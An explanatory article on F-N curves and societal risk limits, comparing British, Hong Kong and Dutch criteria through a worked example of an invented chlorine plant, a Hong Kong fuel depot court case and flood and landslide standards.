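# Extending F-N curves and societal risk limits to million-death and global events

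## What are an F-N curve and a societal risk limit?

An F-N curve shows how often a hazard kills many people at once. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by ten, and accidents with 3 deaths and accidents with 3,000 fit on one chart. A societal risk limit is a line on the same chart. A regulator who adopts one expects the curve for a chemical plant, a dam or a transport route to stay below it. Most official lines stop, or change their rule, near 1,000 deaths. Whether the method could also be used to judge events that kill millions depends on what the curve and the line measure.

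### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a given person. Societal risk is the risk of many deaths in one event. Regulators set separate limits for the two because a hazard can pose a high societal risk even when the individual risk is low.

The British limits for individual risk appear in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy document from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. It treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for nearly all workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It considers a yearly chance below 1 in a million very low for anyone.

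Now take an invented plant that stores chlorine, with 6,000 people living around it. Its engineers have identified three possible accidents:

| Accident | Deaths | Yearly frequency | Deaths × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking valve | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.003 |
| Burst pipe | 40 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.0008 |
| Ruptured tank | 600 | 1 in 5 million | 0.00012 |

The last column adds up to 0.00392 expected deaths per year at the plant, or roughly one death every 255 years. If the wind direction determines who is hit, so that the 6,000 neighbours share the risk evenly, each has a yearly chance of about 1 in 1.5 million of dying in an accident at the plant. That is below even the lowest of the British thresholds, although a single accident could kill 600 people. Each neighbour would face the same yearly risk from a different plant whose only possible accident killed all 6,000 of them once in 1.5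 million years on average.

Crowding has a similar effect. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, a consultancy paper for the oil and chemical industries, compares two sites where individual risk is the same, but societal risk is larger at the second because more people live around it. Nuclear power is a real example. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 1975) put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living nearby at 1 in 5 billion. The worst accident in its calculations would kill 3,300 people soon after the release, with a yearly probability of about one in a billion per plant.

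### Building the curve

We can draw the curve for the chlorine plant by starting with the largest accident and adding the frequency of each smaller one in turn. Only the ruptured tank kills 600 or more, so F(600) is 0.0000002, or 1 in 5 million. The tank and pipe accidents both kill 40 or more, so F(40) is the sum of their frequencies, 0.0000202, or about 1 in 49,500. All three accidents kill at least 3, so F(3) is 0.0010202, or about 1 in 980.

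The curve is flat between these points. No accident on the list kills exactly 100 people, for example, so the frequency of 100 or more deaths is the frequency of the ruptured tank. The curve therefore has three flat steps: one from 1 to 3 deaths, a much lower one from 4 to 40, and the lowest from 41 to 600. Beyond 600 deaths the frequency is zero and the curve drops off the chart. It ends there because the engineers listed no worse accident, though one may be possible.

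The heights of the staircase have a useful property. Add F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on up to F(600):

- 3 values of 0.0010202 make 0.0030606
- 37 values of 0.0000202 make 0.0007474
- 560 values of 0.0000002 make 0.000112

The total is 0.00392, the expected deaths again. This is no accident of the numbers. A burst pipe that kills 40 people contributes its frequency to F(1), to F(2), and to every value up to F(40), so the sum counts it 40 times, once per death. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook from the Dutch technical university, states the same result as an area: the expected number of deaths equals the area under the F-N curve. (The area has to be measured on ordinary axes. Logarithmic ones distort it.)

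So the curve contains the expected deaths and also shows how frequency relates to the size of the accident. The ruptured tank supplies only 3 per cent of the plant's expected deaths, so anyone who saw only the total would hardly know about the tank. Lewis says the total, which industry calls "potential loss of life", is easy to understand and good for comparing designs of one plant, but hides the relation between frequency and size.

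### The limit line

The standard limit line has the formula

F = C / N^a

where C is the frequency that the line allows for one death or more, and a sets how fast the allowed frequency falls as deaths rise. Taking logarithms gives log F = log C − a × log N, which is why the line is straight on the chart, with a slope of −a. At a slope of −1, ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, so that deaths multiplied by frequency is the same all along the line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, from the same university, calls such a line risk neutral. At −2, ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer, and the textbook calls the line risk averse. The usual reason for the steeper slope is that the public may mind the loss of 1,000 people in one explosion more than 1,000 separate deaths on the road.

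A limit line needs a slope and an anchor point, which is a pair of deaths and frequency that the line runs through. The British anchor point comes from HSE, which treats an accident that kills 50 people or more at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament had discussed and ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements, rather than on a theory of acceptable risk. HSE also warned that its criteria might not be valid for very different risks, such as floods from burst dams and crushes in sports stadiums, so the anchor point is a narrow basis for judging a pandemic.

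A later document, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, treats the anchor as a point on a line of slope −1. C is then 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. A line of slope −2 through the same anchor would have C = 0.5. Here is the chlorine plant against both:

| Deaths, N or more | Chlorine plant | Line of slope −1 | Line of slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
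| 3 | 1 in 980 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 18 |
| 40 | 1 in 49,500 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 600 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 720,000 |

The plant passes at every point. The steeper line is twelve times stricter than the other at 600 deaths, but much laxer at 3 deaths. Both lines pass through the same anchor point, so the steeper one is stricter only for events with more deaths than the anchor.

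Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether the line covers a single plant or a whole company. Lewis imagines a company that could not survive accidents with 10 or more deaths more often than once in 10 years, or with 100 or more deaths more often than once in 300 years. A line through those two points has a slope of about −1.5. If the company divides the allowed frequency equally among 30 plants, each plant's line is 30 times lower than the company's. A plant whose risk is well below the company's line may therefore be far above its own limit.

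We learn less than it seems from a plant passing the test, because two plants exactly at the limit can have very different expected deaths. *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides by Høj, an engineering consultant, uses the line F = 0.01/N, which is also the British line at slope −1. If a plant has one possible accident and its curve just touches this line, its expected deaths are 0.01 a year, however many people that accident would kill. If a second plant can have accidents of many sizes and its curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths from 1 to 1,000, its expected deaths are the sum of 0.01/N over that range, which is 0.075 a year, or 7.5 times as many.

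Høj also objects to steep slopes. A slope of −2 in effect weights each death by the number of deaths in the accident, so a death among 1,000 counts a thousand times as much as a death alone. If a single life is valued at 7 million Swiss francs, an accident with 1,000 deaths carries a penalty of nearly 7 trillion francs on top of the value of the lives themselves. Høj would rather analysts model the indirect damage of a large accident than hide it in an exponent. This is a strong objection to using the slope as a measure of harm, but a regulator could still want a steep line for other reasons, such as distrust of the estimates for very large accidents.

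### Unacceptable, ALARP and acceptable

Many charts have two limit lines, which divide the chart into three zones. Above the upper line, the risk is unacceptable, and HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons to allow it. Below the lower line, the risk is broadly acceptable, and regulators do not usually ask for further reductions. The zone between the lines is called the ALARP zone, after the duty to keep a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator in this zone must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly out of proportion to the gain. Lewis points out that the operator must also show that nothing further is worth doing, even if the risk is already in this zone.

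HSE's withdrawn guidance assumed that the lower boundary sits a hundred times below the upper one. On that assumption, the chlorine plant's curve is in the ALARP zone at 3, 40 and 600 deaths, the sizes of its three accidents, but dips below the lower line at some sizes in between, such as 100 deaths. The owner therefore has to consider costs. The same guidance valued an avoided death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested ceiling of 10 for the ratio of costs to benefits, above which the disproportion would be gross. Eliminating the valve leak would prevent 0.003 expected deaths a year, which would justify spending up to about £50,000 a year. Eliminating the tank rupture, the accident with 600 deaths, would prevent 0.00012 expected deaths a year and justify up to about £2,000 a year.

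This sum leaves out clean-up costs and other damage, and HSE accepts higher values where people are especially averse to a risk. Even so, a cost test based on expected deaths gives little weight to rare disasters, so protection against them has to come mainly from the limit line.

### Where the method and its numbers came from

The limit line began with nuclear reactors. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a history by the NRC's historian, traces it to F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert who in 1967 was dissatisfied that regulators picked a few "design basis" accidents and ignored the rest. Farmer proposed considering the whole spectrum of accidents and drew a curve of the highest acceptable probability for each size of release of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope. He bent the curve downward for large releases because he believed the public was more averse to one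 large accident than to many small ones.

Farmer's curve was not yet an F-N limit, because its horizontal axis showed radioactivity rather than deaths and it did not add up the frequencies of all events of a given size or larger. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) showed that it is a probability density. Cox and Baybutt (1982), in *Limit Lines for Risk*, had contrasted it with a cumulative curve on similar grounds, since Farmer's line limits each accident separately. Ten equally frequent accidents could each meet that limit, even though their combined frequency would be ten times that of any one of them. An F-N limit applies to the combined frequency, which is found by adding frequencies from the largest event down.

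The *Reactor Safety Study*, better known as WASH-1400, made curves of frequency against deaths famous. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it. His team had to calculate the risk of reactor accidents because only about 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States, and none had had an accident with a significant release of radioactive material. For air crashes, fires and hurricanes, the team could largely use historical records.

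HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* covers rail, road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001. To draw a curve from these records, an analyst counts the accidents with at least N deaths, for each value of N, and divides by the 35 years. The method doesn't require a theory of why accidents happen, but it is of little use for rare events, since an event that happened once in the period gets a frequency of 1 in 35 per year and an event that never happened gets zero.

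For accidents too rare to observe directly, engineers calculate the frequency from the events that lead to them. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of a system and works back to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it, for which data do exist. At the chlorine plant, the tank might rupture once in 10,000 years, the water curtain meant to catch the gas might fail 1 time in 50, and the wind might blow toward the houses 1 day in 10. Multiplying these gives a chance of 1 in 5 million a year. The NRC did this for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. For one plant, it estimated a yearly chance of 1 in 3 million for 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in 100 million for 1,000 or more.

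Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and past reactor estimates give reason to worry. Wellock recounts that General Electric put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The experts were partly concerned about common causes, such as a fire or manufacturing defect that disables several safeguards together. Rasmussen's team expected to confirm that a core meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, but arrived at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics attacked the study for comparing these uncertain figures with well-measured ones, such as those for air crashes, and the NRC partly rejected it in 1979. Its reputation recovered after the Three Mile Island accident that year, because it had identified the kinds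 of weakness that led to the accident.

The same error could affect the chlorine plant. If whatever ruptures the tank, such as an earthquake, also wrecks the water curtain, the factor of 1 in 50 drops out of the calculation and the frequency of 600 deaths rises from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 100,000. The plant would still meet the limit with a slope of −1, but it would exceed the limit with a slope of −2 by a factor of seven.

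## Why does Hong Kong's limit stop at 1,000 deaths?

Hong Kong has about 6,900 people per square kilometre of land, according to Hung and Lee's *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (2020). Buildings stand on only about a quarter of the land because so much of it is steep. Large stores of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), petrol, explosives and chlorine share this small territory with tower blocks. The chlorine is mainly at waterworks, to disinfect drinking water. Since 1986 a committee of officials has overseen both the stores and any building near them, and judges the danger to the public with an F-N chart. The limit line on this chart slopes down as far as 1,000 deaths and then drops vertically.

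### The chart

Hung and Lee, who work for Hong Kong's Environmental Protection Department, write that the government published interim guidelines early in 1990. *The Environment*, a chapter of an official review, dates their introduction to 1988. The interim chart had only an acceptable zone and an unacceptable one, and 1,000 deaths were unacceptable at any frequency above 1 in a billion a year. In 1993 the government replaced it with a chart that added an ALARP zone between the two but kept the vertical line at 1,000 deaths. The 1993 chart is still in force and appears in the December 2025 edition of the Hong Kong Planning Department's *Miscellaneous Planning Standards and Guidelines* (2025).

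Hong Kong's chart has two sloping lines, both with a slope of −1. The upper line falls from 1 in 1,000 a year for one death or more to 1 in a million for 1,000 or more. The lower line's frequencies are a hundred times smaller, falling from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million. The vertical line at 1,000 deaths continues down to 1 in a billion a year. Hung and Lee call anything rarer than that "effectively non-credible", so the chart has a minimum frequency as well as a cut-off at 1,000 deaths.

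The upper line has the formula F = 0.001/N, which makes it ten times stricter than the British line of the same slope. Here is the invented chlorine plant against both:

| Deaths, N or more | Chlorine plant | British line, slope −1 | Hong Kong's upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 980 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 49,500 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 600 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 600,000 |

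In Hong Kong the plant would fail because of its leaking valve, provided the three people killed were neighbours, since the guidelines exclude people who work on the site. The burst pipe would pass narrowly. The ruptured tank would be in the ALARP zone, at about an eighth of the frequency allowed.

Now suppose that developers build tower blocks beside the plant, so that a ruptured tank would kill 1,200 people instead of 600. The accident is still expected once in 5 million years. That is well within the British limit for 1,200 deaths, which is 1 in 120,000 a year. Hong Kong's limit, however, has dropped to 1 in a billion a year, and the plant exceeds it by a factor of 200.

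### What the vertical line does

The owner could hardly solve this with better equipment. Bringing the frequency down to 1 in a billion would require a water curtain that failed only 1 time in 10,000 instead of 1 in 50, even in an earthquake that had just broken the tank. The realistic choices are smaller tanks, another site, or no tower blocks.

Hung and Lee write that the government set the 1,000-death cut-off to stop companies from putting hazardous plants close to populated areas, and developers from putting homes close to the plants. They also say that Hong Kong's dense population is a reason to pay special attention to accidents with many deaths. The Director of Environmental Protection made the same point in a briefing note that appears in the Court of Final Appeal's judgment on a fuel depot, *Shiu Wing Steel Limited v Director of Environmental Protection* (2006). The director called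 the guideline "the most stringent" in the world.

These are good reasons to have a cut-off, but they don't explain why it is 1,000 deaths rather than 500 or 2,000.

Along the upper line, deaths multiplied by frequency equals 0.001 a year, whether the accident kills 10 people or 900. At 1,000 deaths, one additional death cuts the allowed product to 0.000001, a thousand times less. An early chapter also called *The Environment* describes the government's approach to large accidents as "risk aversion", meaning that the acceptable frequency falls as the consequences grow. Any downward-sloping line fits that definition. Under TU Delft's stricter definition, a slope of −1 is risk neutral, so any risk aversion in the 1993 chart comes entirely from the vertical line.

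Beyond 1,000 deaths the chart has no scale. Take one accident that would kill 1,001 people and another that would kill a million. At a frequency of 1 in 500 million both are unacceptable, and at 1 in 2 billion both drop out of the assessment. This does little harm in a system for judging gas stores and waterworks, where the aim is to keep the possible deaths below 1,000 in the first place. It would be a serious defect in a system for comparing threats to millions of people, because an official could not use the chart to decide which of two such threats deserved more effort. (The upper line, if it continued at the same slope, would reach 1 in a billion only at a million deaths.)

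So the vertical line is close to a prohibition. If an accident at a plant could kill 1,000 neighbours, either the plant or the neighbours should be somewhere else. Officials can still approve a project that breaches the guidelines, but only at a senior level. Where an existing plant fails, the committee looks for ways to reduce the risk.

Much of the daily work of controlling these risks happens before anyone compares an F-N curve with the limit. Each hazardous site has a consultation zone around it, up to 1 kilometre in radius, and the committee considers any proposal that would bring more people into the zone. According to the Planning Department, the committee normally refuses sizable developments. The government also closed an explosives depot on Stonecutters Island, near the urban area, and in 1997 opened a replacement in caverns on a bay of Lantau Island that has no access by land.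 Waterworks installed equipment to absorb escaping chlorine, and some are to make chlorine on site as they need it, which would end the need to store it.

Hung and Lee report that in 1987 about 83,000 people lived with an individual risk above 1 in 100,000 a year from these sites. By 1995 the number was about 1,500, and since 2000 it has been zero. These figures measure individual risk, which has its own limit in the guidelines, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the vertical line at 1,000 deaths.

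### The airport fuel depot

The frequency floor at the bottom of the chart became important in a dispute over how unlikely an accident must be before an assessor may ignore it.

In 2002 Hong Kong's Airport Authority applied to build a jet fuel depot at Tuen Mun, with tanks 40 metres across and 29 metres high, next to a steel mill where workers handled red-hot metal. The South China Morning Post's *Consultant insists risk from aviation fuel tanks acceptable* reported that the mill had about 300 workers and was 56 metres away. A containment wall around the tanks would hold an ordinary leak, but if a tank lost all of its fuel at once, the fuel might surge over the wall, run into the mill and catch fire.

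The authority's consultants knew that tanks elsewhere had failed in this way. They considered the possible causes and dismissed them for this depot because inspectors would monitor corrosion and settlement, quality control would prevent bad welds, and the site was not near a flight path. They calculated the risk by assuming that the worst failure would release 10 per cent of a tank's contents. Officials agreed in April 2002 that a sudden total loss was not a credible event and that its risk did not need to be calculated. The director issued an environmental permit in August. The mill's owner, Shiu Wing Steel, challenged the permit in court and lost twice before the Court of Final Appeal quashed it in July 2006.

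The court began with the chart, on which a frequency of 1 in a billion a year is already unacceptable for an accident that would kill 1,000 people. Nobody "expects" or "predicts" an event that rare, so an assessor who considers only expected events cannot tell whether a project meets the guidelines. A government witness had said that assessors in Hong Kong did not usually quantify risks that good engineering had made insignificant. The judges replied that nobody can know a risk is in the acceptable zone until someone has calculated it.

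They also found that the government had confused an event with its causes. Engineers may be able to rule out every cause they can think of, but tanks have failed for reasons nobody foresaw when they were built. The assessment should therefore include the event if it has happened at similar sites, and the assessor can then adjust its frequency to reflect the new site's better design. This seems right, and the dispute over General Electric's reactor estimate supports it. The court did accept that assessors could ignore fanciful events, such as an attack by Martians, the example used in the lower court hearing.

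Published estimates of the frequency of tank failure ranged from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 100,000 per tank per year. The depot was eventually to have 12 tanks, so without any adjustment for its design, the chance of a sudden total loss somewhere on the site would be between about 1 in 420,000 and 1 in 8,300 a year. Even the lower figure is more than 2,000 times the floor. But the estimates differ by a factor of 50, even though steel fuel tanks are common around the world, so a frequency that a court orders an assessor to produce may still be inaccurate.

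The court based its decision on the wording of Hong Kong's environmental rules, which require a full numerical assessment of hazards to life, and not on a finding that the depot was dangerous. It noted that the British rules were different. An accident at the depot would probably not have reached the 1,000-death cut-off anyway, since the mill had only about 300 workers and the nearest large housing development was at least 3 kilometres away.

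The Airport Authority had the assessment redone. ESR Technology's *Hazard To Life Assessment* included the sudden loss of a whole tank and design changes such as two additional security walls that fuel could not pass through. It identified six possible causes of a total loss, four of which had occurred overseas, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. A spokesman for the mill workers told the South China Morning Post that no threat to personal safety could be acceptable, a standard that no F-N limit could meet. The Environmental Protection Department announced a new conditional permit in *Fuel facility environment permit granted* (2007), less than a year after the judgment.

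### Counting very rare events

Since the judgment, Hung and Lee write, assessors can no longer omit an accident because it seems unlikely. They must consider every accident with a frequency above 1 in a billion a year, the same threshold Dutch assessors use. They may exclude rarer accidents, but if a site has several of these, they must add the frequencies together and check whether the total matters.

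Without this last step, an assessor could hide a large risk by dividing it up, a weakness Farmer's curve also had. Suppose a gas tank rupture would kill more than 1,000 people and has a frequency of 1 in 100 million a year. That is ten times the floor, so the site fails. But if the assessor treated each of 20 equally likely wind directions as a separate accident, each would have a frequency of 1 in 2 billion a year. That is below the floor, so the assessor could delete all 20. Adding the frequencies before comparing them with the floor gives 1 in 100 million again, and the site still fails.

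The assessed risks are usually low. A recent example is *Hazard to Life* (2024), which covers San Tin and Lok Ma Chau, a large development planned for the north of the territory. It examines biogas at a new sewage works, LPG at two fuel stations and an existing high-pressure gas pipeline. It includes F-N curves for each hazard and for all of them combined, in 2032, during construction, and in 2039, when the development would be complete. Every curve is in the acceptable zone. The expected number of deaths is 0.0000176 a year in 2032, or one in about 57,000 years, and 0.0000253 a year in 2039, or one in about 40,000 years.

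Most of that increase comes from the pipeline. Its expected deaths more than double between the two dates, although the pipe itself is the same, because the assessors allowed for the people who would by then live and work nearby. The site also shows how consultation zones determine which hazards need to be assessed. Planners had considered putting part of the development in a rock cavern. Once they dropped the idea, the whole site was more than a kilometre from a waterworks that stores chlorine, so the assessors didn't need to study the chlorine.

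The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Risk Management of Potentially Hazardous Installations* also lists all the older sites as within the guidelines, but describes the work as continuing because the stores and the population around them change.

### A different cut-off for landslides

In the 1990s, Hong Kong's Geotechnical Engineering Office wanted risk criteria for landslides and boulders falling from the city's steep hillsides. Its consultants, ERM-Hong Kong, used the 1993 guidelines for hazardous sites as their benchmark in *Landslides and Boulder Falls from Natural Terrain* (1998). They thought the old cut-off was too restrictive for these hazards, so they moved the vertical line to 5,000 deaths and made the range between 1,000 and 5,000 a zone of "intense scrutiny".

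An event might have a 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing 2,000 people. If the cause is a gas store, the risk is a hundred times too high, and the project should not go ahead. If the cause is a landslide, the event falls in the scrutiny zone, where engineers must examine the case closely but need not reject it. The victims might be the same people in the same buildings, so the two cut-offs can't both measure how bad it is to lose 2,000 lives.

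A likelier explanation is that the government has different choices in the two cases. It can refuse a permit for a gas store or send it to an island, but a hillside is already there, and often so are the homes below it. If engineers found that a slope might bury 1,500 people once in 50 million years, a limit of 1 in a billion would oblige the government to clear the homes or strengthen the slope to a standard that nobody could check. A near-prohibition is therefore much more useful for hazards the government can refuse than for natural ones.

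The consultants offered two versions of the landslide chart, and the Geotechnical Engineering Office's *Landslide Risk Management and the Role of Quantitative Risk Assessment Techniques* (2025) still contains both. The office prefers the version without a broadly acceptable zone. On that chart, every risk below the upper limit and outside the scrutiny zone is in the ALARP zone, however small.

Both versions are still interim, 27 years after the consultants proposed them. The office intends to settle the criteria once it has enough experience from trial use, and says the choice involves social and political considerations as well as science. Trials on individual slopes can show engineers whether the criteria are workable, but they will provide very little evidence about whether 5,000 deaths is the right place for the line, because landslides that deadly are too rare for a trial to include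 one.

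## How do Dutch, British and dam-safety limits treat larger events?

Hong Kong's vertical line is one way to deal with accidents that could kill thousands. The Dutch line for industrial sites is steep enough to have much the same effect without a vertical drop. Britain has two fixed points and no official line beyond them, and Australia's line for dams goes flat at 100 deaths. The choice of limit matters more for floods than for chemical accidents, because floods have killed more people at once. A storm surge killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands in 1953, and dam failures in the Chinese province of Henan killed tens of thousands in August 1975.

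### The Dutch guide value

TU Delft gives the Dutch line for industrial sites as F = 0.001/N², applied from 10 deaths upward. The line allows 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, 100 or more once in 10 million years, and 1,000 or more once in a billion years. Dutch policy calls societal risk "group risk", which Provincie Zuid-Holland (2023), the provincial government for Rotterdam and The Hague, defines as the chance that an accident kills ten or more people.

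The invented chlorine plant, which met the British line easily and failed in Hong Kong only because of its leaking valve, is well above the Dutch line:

| Deaths, N or more | Chlorine plant | British line, slope −1 | Hong Kong's upper line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 49,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 49,500 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
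| 600 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 360 million |

The plant exceeds the Dutch line by a factor of two at 10 deaths and by a factor of 72 at 600.

Dutch and Hong Kong assessors both ignore accidents with a frequency below 1 in a billion a year. The Dutch limit line falls to that frequency at 1,000 deaths, so any accident with more deaths is either over the line or too rare to count. Hong Kong's officials get the same result by drawing a vertical line at 1,000 deaths.

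The Dutch line has a much weaker legal effect, however, because it is a guide value. A local authority may approve a site that exceeds the line if it gives its reasons, and it must also give reasons for accepting a risk below the line.

### Where the slope of −2 comes from

Høj objected that a slope of −2 gives each death in a large accident a far greater weight than a death alone. TU Delft offers a different justification, which starts from a limit for the whole country. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed this rule for any one kind of hazard:

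E + k × σ ≤ 100 × β

E is the expected number of deaths per year in the country, σ is the standard deviation of the yearly number of deaths, and k is the weight given to σ. The committee proposed a k of 3. β is a policy factor that depends on how voluntary the risk is and who benefits from it. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for living near a factory.

TU Delft compares two activities. One has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person, and the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year. The standard deviation, though, is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second uses up nearly ten times as much of the national allowance. (The textbook prints about 0.1 for both, because its example uses N where the formula needs N².)

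For a rare accident with N deaths and yearly frequency F, the standard deviation of yearly deaths is close to N × √F. To keep this constant, an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer, which gives a line of slope −2. A line of slope −1 keeps the expected deaths constant instead. A government might care about year-to-year variation for practical reasons, such as the number of hospital beds or the cost of rebuilding a town, without believing that a death in a large accident is worse than one in a small accident.

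The next step is to divide the national allowance among the sites. If there are n independent sites, and the expected deaths are small enough to ignore, each site gets a line of slope −2 with

C = (100 × β / (k × √n))²

With 1,000 sites, a k of 3 and a β of 0.03, C comes to 0.001, the value for the Dutch industrial line. But the same textbook lists a β of 0.01 for factories, which would make the line nine times stricter. The formula explains the slope well, but it doesn't independently confirm the line's height, since someone has to choose β to make the numbers match.

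### What the Environment Act changed

The Dutch Environment Act took effect in January 2024. Officials still test individual risk at each location, but "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds replace group risk, according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* by NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety.

An attention area is the zone around a hazard where people inside buildings may not have enough protection in an accident without extra measures. The Dutch government note *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023) explains that the areas are meant to help local authorities weigh safety openly and early, when they plan new buildings. Both chambers of parliament had asked for these areas.

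This definition contains no frequency and no number of deaths. At the chlorine plant, officials would draw the area that the gas could reach, then ask who should live there and whether the buildings could keep the gas out. They wouldn't need to know whether the tank would rupture once in 100,000 years or once in 5 million, which is an advantage when the frequency is uncertain. But they couldn't use an attention area alone to judge whether a plant that threatens 600 people is a bigger problem than one that threatens 60 but is far more likely to fail.

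South Holland's policy for the new act still includes the old guide value line, as a reference where group risk has been calculated or for comparison where officials have only described the risk in words.

### Floods in the Netherlands

About 100 areas of the Netherlands each depend on a ring of dikes and high ground to stay dry. TU Delft sets an example limit for one of them, using a β of 0.1 because people do not choose the flood risk but get some benefit from living in a prosperous delta.

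The example begins with individual risk. The government's proposed minimum in 2014 was that nobody should have a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. If one person in ten would die when an area floods, which TU Delft considers a cautious estimate, the area may flood at most once in 10,000 years. The societal limit comes from the formula for C. With 100 dike rings, C is 0.11, so the line is 0.11/N². The two limits compare as follows:

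| Deaths if the area floods | Limit from individual risk | Limit from societal risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 million |

The individual risk limit is stricter than the societal one for areas where a flood could kill up to about 33 people. Where 10,000 people could drown, the societal limit is 90,000 times stricter than the individual one and allows such a flood about once in 900 million years. No engineer could show that a dike meets this limit, because dikes are long banks of earth, often centuries old, and nobody has storm records covering that long a period.

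The formula's use of 100 is also a problem because it assumes that the dike rings fail independently. A storm surge hits a whole coast, and in 1953 one broke dikes in many places during the same night. If all 100 areas always flooded together, the national allowance would require a C of 0.0011, a hundred times stricter than in the example. The true figure lies between these two values and depends on how storms behave rather than on the strength of any one dike.

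The committee based its values on accident statistics, assuming that past accident rates show what society accepts. Its national rule would allow a flood as deadly as the one in 1953 about once in 300,000 years. The Dutch responded to the 1953 flood with decades of work on their coastal defences, so it is poor evidence of what they were willing to accept.

The flood standards that the Netherlands adopted in 2017 each set a tolerable yearly probability that a particular flood defence fails. The government considers possible deaths when it sets a standard, along with individual risk and the balance of costs and damage. But the standard itself contains no N, so an engineer can check a dike without an F-N curve. For ordinary dikes, the strictest standards are around 1 in 100,000 a year, thousands of times laxer than the limit in the example for 10,000 deaths. The Netherlands therefore has one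 of the steepest societal limits for factories but does not apply anything so steep to flooding, its largest hazard.

### Britain's industrial anchor point

HSE has adopted only one societal limit for industrial sites, the anchor point of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. In its 2001 policy document, HSE referred readers elsewhere for ways of extending the point to other numbers of deaths. The limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 100,000 a year if the point were extended along the slope of −1 in HSE's withdrawn guidance, but HSE never announced where the line should end.

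Even without a line, the point places some limit on larger accidents. F is cumulative, so an F-N curve can never rise as N grows, and a plant that meets the limit at 50 deaths cannot have accidents with 5,000 deaths more often than once in 5,000 years. This is a very lax limit for accidents of that size. A plant whose only accident would kill 5,000 people once in 6,000 years would meet the criterion with nearly one expected death a year, yet a plant whose only accident would kill 50 people once in 4,000 years would fail with about one expected death in 80 years.

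HSE wrote that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". That is an argument for a vertical cut-off, but HSE did not say how many deaths would be too extreme.

The anchor point also has less influence on decisions than Hong Kong's chart. In its now-withdrawn guidance, HSE told inspectors that it was not current policy to enforce reductions where a risk was purely societal. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and larger ones could wait until the end of a plant's life. HSE had also come to prefer expected deaths as its main measure, because research had questioned whether large accidents should carry extra weight.

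For new buildings near a hazardous site, the 2001 criteria begin with individual risk. HSE advises against significant housing where a resident's yearly chance of death would exceed 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds where it would be below 1 in a million. It looks more closely at the number of people and how vulnerable they are only when the risk is between those figures. Residents near the chlorine plant have a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.5 million, so HSE would not object to tower blocks at that level of risk, even if they raised the possible deaths from 600 to 1,200. In Hong Kong, that increase would put the plant 200 times over the limit.

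Before 2001, Britain also had a "national scrutiny line" for the transport of dangerous goods. An advisory committee that studied the risk of moving these goods by road, rail and sea had endorsed the limit based on Canvey Island for individual places, while the scrutiny line applied to the whole country. If the national total exceeded the line, officials were to examine the trade more closely but did not have to stop it. A British task force later used the same idea for asteroids.

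The 2001 framework remains in force. In June 2025 HSE was moving it to web pages and had no plans to change its principles.

### Britain's nuclear target

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power stations. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). The fixed point for nuclear power comes from the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, which concluded in 1990 that an accident causing one hundred to several hundred deaths should happen no more than once in 100,000 years.

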